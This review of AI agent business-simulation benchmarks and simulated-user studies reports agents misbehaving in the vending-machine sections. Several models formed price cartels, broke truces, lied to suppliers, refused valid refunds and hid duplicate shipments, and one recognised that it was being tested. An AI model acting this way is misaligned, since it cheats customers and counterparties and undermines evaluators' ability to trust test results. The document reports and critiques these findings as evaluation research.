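The best-known example is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500 and owes a fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try to switch the terms, deliveries come late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

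Other business simulations follow the same design. They run for a fixed number of simulated days, and rent and fees come due whether or not the agent acts. Results arrive late, so a poor product may look like a success until the refunds start. The score is how much money the agent has at the end, sometimes counting stock or unpaid bills.

One year of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and produce). The test is long in turns, but the year is only a date in the software. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes simulated time scarcer by having actions use it up. Checking a balance takes 10 minutes of a ten-hour working day and sending a message to a supplier takes 30, so an agent that sends twenty messages can do nothing else that day.

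Scores on Vending-Bench 2 roughly doubled during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 early in the year. By mid-November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th with $9,628. Its orders were too small to get wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also identified the situation as a test and recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a set price sensitivity and base level of sales. Andon Labs attributes the model's poor result only partly to its reluctance to take risks.

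### Price fixing, broken truces and unpaid refunds

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. In the July 2026 games, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy tourist street. The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes one episode. All three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the lower price, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to punish it. The management answered every report by saying it might or might not act, and it never did.

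Behavior has not improved steadily from one Claude model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds, whereas Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and showed none of the deception. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the old behavior. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

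In July, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, and paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

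GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Until then, Andon Labs had used GPT models as its example of good scores without misconduct. That description fits GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a price agreement in July intending to break it. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

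Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The rule sensibly separates lying from forgetting, but it may make forgetful models look slightly more honest than they are. Once compaction has removed the real price from the context, a false price counts as a mistake unless the reasoning shows that the model made it up.

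The counts are small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least as wide as 9 of 12 games against 4 of 12 would occur about 10% of the time. The September models played only four Arena games, and a model that colluded in half of all games would have a 6% chance of colluding in none of those four, so Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are stronger evidence than the absence of collusion in its games.

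Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals from Opus 5, which matters because an agent can't form a cartel without a partner. The share of truces broken would be more informative than the number, because an agent that agrees to more truces has more to break. Testing each new model against the same rivals and publishing the number of agreements and refund requests would make the results comparable.

These games also reward misconduct, because the instructions make money the only goal and no authority ever steps in. Several models wrote in their reasoning that the customers were not real, and Fable 5 gave this as a reason for not paying one. The results show what the models are willing to do for profit when nobody enforces the rules and perhaps nobody gets hurt, but they are poor estimates of how often the models would cheat real customers.

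### When more reasoning meant less memory

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but ran the business much worse. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supplier's "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high and often left the machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

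This result surprised Andon Labs, so it repeated the test with Opus 4.8's reasoning effort lowered from "Max" to "High". The model then earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. At Max, it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at High and gone through more than twice as many context compactions. Andon Labs suggests that the extra reasoning filled the context sooner, so compaction happened more often and the model forgot more of what it had learned.

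This hypothesis is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate compaction, because turning down the effort also changes how the model makes each decision. Compaction also can't explain the whole gap between the two models, because Opus 4.8 at High used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 did at Max and still earned less. Andon Labs found that Fable 5's earnings stayed in roughly the same range at every effort level. In tests by Salle and colleagues, compacting earlier didn't measurably lower scores. A better experiment would keep the reasoning effort fixed and vary how much text the model can hold before compaction starts.

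In E-Commerce Bench, when any model's conversation passes 120,000 tokens, the software deletes the oldest messages until it has freed about 60,000. It doesn't summarize what it deletes, but the agent can keep up to 20 notes that aren't removed with the messages. Over 90 runs, the software cut messages 1,495 times, or about 17 times per run.

Under the same context limit, Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns and lost about four times as much text as fits in its context, while GPT-5.5 lost 28 times as much because it took more turns and brought in far more text with each one. How much an agent forgets during a simulated year therefore depends partly on how it works, which is a good reason to report the number of compactions with every score.

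### Suppliers who can be talked into anything

A language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object that such a supplier can reward an agent's unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might win a large discount by promising ten years of orders when it will run the machine for only one year. Its profit would then partly measure how easily it can persuade another language model. When Opus 5.5 invented its $1.00 soda price, the new supplier matched it. A real wholesaler might also have matched the price, or might have asked for an invoice as proof.

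In CEO-Bench, by Chen and co-authors, fixed rules determine almost everything in the simulation. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and support, negotiates with business clients, and can write programs to analyze the company's records. Each simulated customer has a hidden maximum price and a hidden minimum quality, and subscribes only if the product meets both. The agent has to infer these limits from sales, cancellations and simulated social media posts, while competitors and the economy keep changing.

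Most models went bankrupt before day 500. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended with more than $1 million, and only in their best runs. No model matched a simple program that follows fixed business rules without a language model. The models tested date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Judging each model by the best of its three runs overstates its typical performance. A model with a 30% chance of ending a run above $1 million has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three runs.

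In E-Commerce Bench, an agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online stores for a simulated year, with products and suppliers based on data from Alibaba's shopping platforms. Fixed bargaining rules determine each supplier's price and whether it accepts an offer, and a language model only words the replies. About a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models tested, ending with about ¥1.43 million on average. The best open-weight model was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by the same team that built the benchmark, so an independent repeat would be useful.

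*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run one online store for a simulated year, with no negotiation. The agent chooses from 98,843 real products whose simulated demand follows real sales histories. It pays for each item as soon as a customer orders it, but learns about late shipments, returns and bad reviews only later. The researchers tested eight models with two kinds of agent software. The better-equipped software, which adds planning, memory and the ability to run code, raised final assets by 53% on average, so a score reflects both the model and its software.

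Three people with no experience of online selling also played MerchantBench and ended with an average of RMB 217,610. The best AI combination reached 27.3% of that. Three people are too few to show how well people generally do, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due only to a lucky choice of participants. Ten of the 16 AI combinations beat a rule-based program, some narrowly.

In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days from a shared warehouse and pays for each restocking visit. Four of the five models tested, which included recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, earned less than a rule-based inventory program.

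| Simulation | Business | Length | What decides prices and sales | Comparison with a rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | One vending machine | 365 days | A language model for suppliers, a formula for shoppers | – |
| CEO-Bench | Software company | 500 days | Almost entirely rules | No model matched it |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online stores | 365 days | Rules, which a language model puts into words | – |
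| MerchantBench | One online store | 365 days | Rules, without negotiation | 10 of 16 combinations beat it |
| AutoVend | 20 vending machines | 180 days | Rules, without negotiation | One of five models beat it |

A rule-based market is harder to manipulate, but it isn't necessarily realistic. The AutoVend team checked its simulator against eight weeks of real sales that it hadn't used in building it. The simulated total was within 0.7% of the real one, although the errors for individual machines and weeks added up to 47% of sales. The team didn't check its assumptions about how shoppers react to prices, which matter a lot when the agent sets the prices. A rule-based supplier also responds only to the tactics its designers thought of. Language-model suppliers are therefore better for finding out what an agent will say to get its way, though rule-based markets are better for measuring how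 well it manages a business.

### Why five runs are few

Early luck compounds in a growing business. An agent that finds a cheap supplier in the first week has more money to reinvest in the second, so two runs of the same agent can end with very different results.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent starts with $500 and that its balance grows by 50% in a good month and 10% in a bad one, with equal chances of each. Every month that turns out good instead of bad multiplies the final balance by 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36:

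| Good months out of 12 | Final balance |
|---|---|
| 4 | $5,426 |
| 6 | $10,090 |
| 8 | $18,762 |

About 39% of runs would have at most four good months or at least eight. The average final balance is about $11,650 with a standard deviation of about $6,630, so an average over five runs has a standard error of 6,630 / √5, or about $2,970. If two identical agents each had five runs, the difference between their averages would have a standard deviation of about $4,190. That is more than the $3,839 that separated second place from tenth on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard in September.

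By the 16 / d² rule from the section on randomized trials, it would take about 130 runs of each agent to show that one such agent earns 20% more than another. Vending-Bench 2's published results vary less than this calculation assumes, probably because a single machine can sell only a limited amount and the compounding slows once it reaches that limit. Even so, Andon Labs lists Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181, effectively a tie. Gemini 4 Carbon's $970 lead over GPT-6 Astra is also smaller than the ± $1,074 on Astra's score.

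Results can vary much more between runs for some agents than for others. In MerchantBench, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 3.3% of the average for GPT-5.6 Sol with the simpler software to 55.1% for Qwen3.7-Max with the fuller software. Qwen3.7-Max with the fuller software also had the highest average, RMB 59,460, but with three runs the standard error of that average is about RMB 19,000, nearly three times its lead over the next-best combination.

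Researchers can remove some of this noise by exposing every agent to the same chance events. CEO-Bench uses separate random number generators for different parts of its world, so that an agent's actions in one area don't change the chance events in another. E-Commerce Bench fixes its customers and suppliers in a similar way, but the model's own replies still vary from run to run. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs but not in others, so Fan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that any difference in outcome comes from the agent and not from chance.

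Averages of compounding results also give a lot of weight to the luckiest run. Andon Labs' leaderboard can show the geometric mean instead, which multiplies the results and takes a root, so one very good run counts for less. But a single run that ends with nothing makes the whole score zero.

### What the final balance hides

An agent could earn $12,000 by day 250 and then lose $2,000 because it keeps forgetting to restock. It would still end with more money than an agent that earns $9,000 at a steady pace, but a company could safely leave only the steadier agent in charge for another year.

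In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, built up a cash reserve and then became more passive, and it lost all its customers partway through the simulation. It is still one of the three models whose best run ended above $1 million. Fable 5 had fewer customers at its peak but kept them, and it continued adjusting its strategy until late in the run.

MerchantBench measures neglect more directly. The agent gets a chance to act every 12 simulated hours, and the benchmark reports the 30-day stretch in which it used the fewest chances. Qwen3.7-Max, the top earner, used only 22.2% of its chances during its least active stretch. The human players never missed one. But acting often doesn't guarantee higher earnings, since GPT-5.6 Sol with the simpler software used 99.4% of its chances and earned less than Qwen3.7-Max.

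Another sign of competence over time is whether an agent gets better at its job. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining the price down as the year went on, even though their money grew. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud, a weakness that the final balance alone would not reveal.

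Researchers could test whether an agent's performance decays by copying the business on, say, day 300 and giving the copy to a new instance of the same model, with the agent's notes but none of its conversation. If the new instance does better over the next 30 days, the accumulated context was probably harming the original agent's performance. Comparing the agent's profit in the first and last months isn't enough to measure decay, because season, stock and competition change in between.

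Misconduct can raise the balance. An agent that refuses a valid $5 refund scores $5 higher than if it had paid, unless the simulation makes customers stay away afterwards. Simulations can penalize misconduct, as AutoVend does with a fine of 1,000 yuan for every expired product sold. But fines discourage only the offenses that the simulation detects, so researchers still need to read what the agent wrote to its suppliers, customers and rivals, and report what they find separately from the balance.

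### Project Vend and real customers

Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to move the test into the physical world with Project Vend, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic told the agent that it could stock more unusual items than snacks and drinks. By August 2025, seven AI-run machines stood in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). People helped with physical work such as restocking, for a fee.

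The biggest difference between the simulation and the real offices was the customers. In Vending-Bench 2, sales follow a formula, and customers write to the agent to demand refunds. In the real offices, customers could message the agent on Slack, a workplace chat service, to suggest new products and place custom orders. They could keep talking until they got what they wanted, try again the next day and tell their colleagues what had worked.

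People could push the shop into bad decisions. In December 2025, Anthropic's testers and journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* tried out a kiosk run by one AI agent, with a second acting as its chief executive. According to a summary of Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent had $1,000 to spend and ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, which ruined the business. A simulation that calculates drink sales with a formula leaves out people who might encourage such purchases for fun.

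The shop started with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and improved in a second phase, when Anthropic used Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The newer shopkeeper was much better at dealing with people who acted in good faith. But Anthropic also rewrote the instructions, provided new tools and introduced other AI agents as colleagues, so the improvement wasn't all due to the better models. Anthropic added no new defenses against the things that might go wrong, and the shop may still fail with manipulative customers.

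Project Vend has limits that the simulations don't. Nobody can rerun a month with the same customers and a different model, and people in the offices of AI companies are probably keener than most to see what they can get an AI to do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project grew beyond such offices into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

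Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI agents invent businesses and compete for real profits. By early December 2026, eight of the businesses on its page had made between zero and four sales each and had lost between $18 and $503. These results show the difficulty of finding customers, which Vending-Bench 2 largely removes by giving the agent a machine on a San Francisco street. The losses don't prove that the agents will fail, since many new businesses lose money at first.

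## Whether simulated users react to an AI as people do

The customers in Project Vend did things that no sales formula predicts, and a language model playing the customer may miss them too. Whether a simulated user is a good enough substitute depends on what the test is for. There are at least four standards it could meet:

| Standard | What researchers have to compare |
|---|---|
| Sounding like a person | The wording, length and tone of messages |
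| Giving the same task results | How often the AI succeeds with simulated users and with people |
| Reacting alike | How the next message differs when the AI's reply differs |
| Changing alike | How the user's state and behavior develop over weeks |

A simulated customer can meet one standard and fail the next. It can write just like a real customer but stay cheerful after a rude reply. Another can react realistically within every conversation but carry too much of the reaction into the next day.

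### Customer service with real and simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and online orders. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study 451 people did so, with tasks such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Then 31 models played the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

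Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four concern behavior: communication style, how customers give out information, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. The other two measure agreement with people on the agent's success rates and on ratings of its service. For each habit that makes up a behavior score, the researchers calculated:

similarity = 100 × 2 × the smaller rate / the sum of both rates

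For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite expression such as "please", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tended to give more details at once and were less likely to accuse the agent. The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as customers than with people, completing up to 77.8% of tasks compared with 63.6%.

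The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, while groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with each other. But when the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. Qwen3-235B had the best style score in the main comparison (60.8), but the agent's success rates with it were no closer to those with people (11.7 points apart). A developer who wants to estimate how often an agent will succeed may therefore be better off with a simulator that sounds less human.

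These figures have two limits. The participants were acting out assigned tasks, and a customer who really wants a refund may be angrier or more persistent. What counts as success is also debatable, since people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures.

### Which people the simulated customer resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark's retail tasks to examine how results depend on the user. With GPT-4o as the agent in both cases, the success rate on 115 tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that switched to a newer simulator between two tests could easily mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in its agent. The newer model may also have seen the tasks during training, in which case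 it would know more about them than a typical customer.

The researchers then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks, with about 40 participants in most groups. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (p < 0.001). The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

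Seshadri and colleagues chose the 18 tasks so that success rates with the simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. That average nearly equals the success rate with speakers of Standard American English, but is about 11 points higher than the rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulated customer can therefore give an accurate average for one group while seriously overstating success for another.

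The paper also concludes that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks. People succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs. Part of this gap could come from selecting tasks because the agent had failed them every time. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so it would probably do better on the selected tasks in a second set of runs with the same simulated customer. Running that second set would have shown how much of the gap was due to selection.

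Failures with real and simulated customers also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of those with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Developers who study only simulated failures would learn a lot about the agent's mistakes but too little about how to help customers who misread something or leave out a detail.

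### Feedback between user and AI

Similar success rates don't show that the user and the AI influence each other in a realistic way. To study that, researchers need real and simulated conversations with the same AI. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected both for *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama side by side and then ranked them, once for each of four themes, including a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and the AI behavior they wanted.

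On average, the simulated users ranked the four versions in the same order as the people did, but they predicted individual choices poorly. A simulated user picked the real person's favorite in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing and 68.8% for how often people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite. The simulated users also ranked whichever version came first in the text as the best in 44.9% of cases, and whichever came last in only 7.2%. This bias probably didn't change the average ranking because the researchers had randomized the order of the versions.

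A grader scored each message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which for users meant praising the assistant excessively or agreeing with it without good reason. People averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41. People were less sycophantic than the AI they were talking to, while simulated users were more so.

To see how each side affected the other, the researchers took conversations with at least three user messages, which came from 505 of the participants, and fitted what statisticians call a cross-lagged panel regression. In simplified form, it consists of two equations:

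user's scoreₜ = b × AI's scoreₜ₋₁ + c × user's scoreₜ₋₁ + baseline + random variation

AI's scoreₜ = d × user's scoreₜ₋₁ + k × AI's scoreₜ₋₁ + baseline + random variation

The coefficient b is the path from the AI to the user, and d is the path from the user to the AI. Each equation includes the party's own previous score, so b doesn't just reflect that flattering users tend to stay flattering. The baseline differs between participants and between conversations.

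The researchers repeated the analysis for relationship-seeking, which means treating the other party as a friend instead of as a tool or a customer:

| Path | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, AI to user | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Sycophancy, user to AI | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, AI to user | 0.074 | −0.016 |
| Relationship-seeking, user to AI | 0.139 | −0.084 |

In conversations between people and an AI, sycophancy on either side predicted slightly more of it on the other side a turn later. The AI's sycophancy also predicted more sycophancy from simulated users a turn later, and a direct test found no significant difference between the strength of this link in simulated users and in people (difference −0.008, p = 0.63). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.02, so the simulated reaction could still be about 70% weaker than the human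 one or about 40% stronger.

The path from the user to the AI had the opposite sign from the one in human conversations. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the AI became less so, and the difference was clear (−0.268, p < 0.001). This matters because the simulator replaced only the user, yet the AI under test appeared to respond to flattery from simulated users and from people in opposite ways.

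The range of scores may explain this. About 90% of people's scores were at the minimum of 1, so the human figure describes what happens when someone who rarely flatters the AI does so a little. Simulated users flattered it all the time. An AI might return an occasional compliment but hold back when compliments never stop, in which case the same curve would slope upwards over the range of people's scores and downwards over the range of simulated users' scores. Comparing only messages with similar scores would test this explanation. If it is right, researchers could fix much of the problem by making simulated users flatter the AI less.

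For relationship-seeking, neither path matched between simulated and real users. How much closeness a simulated user sought depended strongly on how much it had sought in its previous message (coefficient 0.581) and hardly at all on the AI. This is the more worrying result for tests of AI companions, because researchers can't use a simulated user that seeks closeness whatever the AI does to find out which AI encourages attachment.

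The coefficients show which variables predict others, but not necessarily which cause them. For example, both sides of a conversation about a bereavement may be warm throughout because of the topic, and the separate baselines only partly correct for this. The simulator was also GPT-4o with a simple persona, a method that Kirk and colleagues describe as common but relatively naive.

### When users push back

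Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested one reaction more directly. From the WildChat logs, Huang selected conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A simulator then wrote the user's next message from the same opening, and a grader labeled whether the real and simulated messages pushed back. The main measure compares two differences:

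stance gap = (simulated pushback after a challenge − after an endorsement) − (the same difference for real users)

Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. The stance gap was therefore about −12 percentage points (95% confidence interval −17 to −8).

Luna seemed to react to whether the assistant was right. Huang had another model judge this and split the results:

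| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view, and was right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's view, and was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, objected that the argument was wrong.

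A simulated user that often disputes its own mistaken belief would be a serious flaw in a long test of whether an AI feeds a user's false beliefs. It would break the feedback loop and make the AI look safer than it is.

The size of the stance gap is less certain than the table may suggest. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."). In a small sample of these, about half were a way of insisting. Counting half of all such messages as pushback shrinks the gap to 5 to 8 points, and counting all of them removes it. Language models assigned all the labels, and one of two alternative graders found a gap close to zero. The influence of correctness, by contrast, appeared under every definition of pushback that Huang tried.

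Claude Opus 5.5, simulating users in a smaller set of 200 conversations, pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. It disagreed far more often than real users, but the gap between its two rates was closer to theirs than Luna's was. Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed less often than real users, after 13.5% of challenges and 7.1% of endorsements. Researchers who choose a simulator by its average rate of disagreement could therefore pick one whose rate hardly depends on whether the AI agrees with it. Huang recommends measuring this sensitivity for each simulator.

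The comparison covers only users who replied. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, whereas Luna left more often after an endorsement. Over many sessions, these departures could matter as much as what users write, because people who dislike being contradicted may stop using the AI.

### Moods over six simulated days

Vaid and Whillans (2026) examined whether simulated people's states vary from day to day as real people's do in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*. They created 300 employees with personality traits drawn from published research, and a model wrote an account of six workdays for each. Other models read the accounts and rated each employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense that it was safe to speak up at the end of each day. Of the 36 models, 34 finished. None of the employees talks to an AI assistant, so the benchmark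 concerns change over time in general.

The models usually got the direction of effects right. Links between personality and average state had the expected sign in 84.3% of cases, and links between a day's circumstances and that day's state did in 72.6%. But the daily links were far too weak, with within-person correlations of about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published studies of people. Squaring these correlations shows that each circumstance accounted for about 0.25% of day-to-day variation in the simulation, compared with 4% to 49% in people.

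The simulated employees' states did change from day to day. In 26 of the 34 models, the split between lasting differences among employees and daily variation within each employee was about right. Some models got the amount of daily variation wrong, by more than 50% in the worst case. The more general problem was that the variation was too weakly related to what happened that day.

The source of this problem is less clear. Every model read the same accounts, which one model had written. If those accounts barely reflected the day's circumstances, no reader could have found a strong link, which would explain why the correlations were equally weak in models of all sizes. Changing the rating instructions made no difference either. Vaid and Whillans attribute the weakness to the simulation process as a whole. Having people read and rate the same accounts would show whether the problem comes from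 how the accounts were written or how the models read them.

If simulated users respond to an AI in the same muted way, a month-long test would find the right kinds of harm but underestimate them. A designer can also make simulated users react too strongly, as TSJ may do by letting a trait move across its entire scale in five days.

A persona can also fade when nothing in the conversation gives it a reason to change. In the study of simulated people with ADHD, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that observers' ratings of strong symptoms fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale between turns 6 and 18, while the simulated people's ratings of themselves rose by 0.2. The other speaker asked only simple, neutral questions. The observers were language models that read everything the persona had written up to that point, so their ratings might have fallen further if they had read only the latest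 messages.

The decline ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 points for GPT-5.1. In a test of a wellbeing chatbot, such a decline could be mistaken for successful treatment. The study covers change within one conversation, not over weeks.

### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Showing a simulator how people write improves its style more reliably than its reactions. Hong and colleagues collected 135,915 messages that real users had sent in reply to an AI assistant. Before each turn, their software found three messages written in similar situations and gave them to the simulator as examples. With these examples, the content of the conversations became more like that of real ones for 11 of 12 models. But the simulators' explicit feedback, such as disliking a reply, became more like real users' feedback for only three of the ten models with complete results.

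Of the 12 models, Hunyuan-3 came closest to real users in style, but in 82% of its conversations, none of its four self-reported states, which included progress towards its goal, changed after the first turn. Other models were told what each score meant and had to give evidence before choosing one, and their states stayed the same in at most 5.7% of conversations. The researchers gave the two sets of instructions to different models, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the instructions.

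Huang also showed Luna examples of real users' replies to similar challenges or endorsements. Its overall rate of pushback came closer to that of people, but it still pushed back about equally often after challenges (24.0%) and endorsements (23.5%). In a second attempt, Huang told Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna's rates of pushback after challenges and endorsements then differed by 12 points, compared with 10 points among real users in the same sample. But the instruction specified the reaction that the test measures, so Luna may have followed it without becoming more like a person in other ways.

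Detailed instructions can also make a simulator worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

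Another approach is to train a model specifically to act as a user. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained for user simulation or human-like behavior, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2, well below the best general-purpose model. Three of them are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but size alone doesn't explain HumanLike-7B's score of 59.8, because Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model from which its developers built it, scored 69.5. Zhou and colleagues think the specialized models struggled to follow complex role-playing instructions. Training on real customer-service conversations might still help, and they suggest it as a next step.

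Choosing a larger model, or one that ranks higher on ordinary benchmarks, does not reliably make simulated users more realistic either. In the customer-service study, more capable OpenAI models simulated users more realistically, but this pattern did not hold reliably in other model families. In the workplace benchmark, a medium-sized model, Gemma-2-27B, came closest to people in how much its states varied from day to day.

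### An assistant trained on imperfect users

Simulated users can still be useful for training an AI, even if they differ from people in many ways. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask better questions before it wrote a description for an image generator. The simulated user had the full description of a photograph but began with an incomplete request, and the model earned a reward for each missing detail it recovered. In simulated tests that allowed one question per missing detail, training raised the share of missing details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%.

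The researchers then asked 76 people to recreate photographs with the trained and untrained assistants. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per image with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. Similarity between the generated image and the photograph improved by 0.016 during the conversation with the trained assistant and by 0.0085 with the untrained one. These gains are small on a scale where identical images score 1, and they don't show whether people thought the images were better. Still, the trained assistant, which had learned entirely from simulated users, helped real people get closer matches with fewer questions.

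Training with simulated users helped real people even though the simulation got their patience wrong. Some simulated users could stop answering early, but the software chose the stopping point at random before the conversation, so the quality of the questions couldn't affect it. Real people stopped sooner when the assistant asked better questions, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough. Training with the impatient simulated users brought no clear advantage, even when the researchers tested the assistant on other impatient simulated users.

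The training probably worked because the simulated user only had to answer factual questions about a picture that never changed. It didn't need to grow attached to the assistant, resent being contradicted or change its mind. Training an AI companion on simulated users would depend on those reactions and would amplify any errors in them. For example, if the simulated users sought closeness whatever the companion did, training wouldn't teach it which of its replies encourage dependence.

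### A comparison over weeks

None of these studies follows people and simulated users as they use the same AI for weeks. Most cover a single conversation or task at a time, and the workplace benchmark has simulated days but no AI assistant. They provide no direct evidence on the fourth standard, whether simulated users and people change alike.

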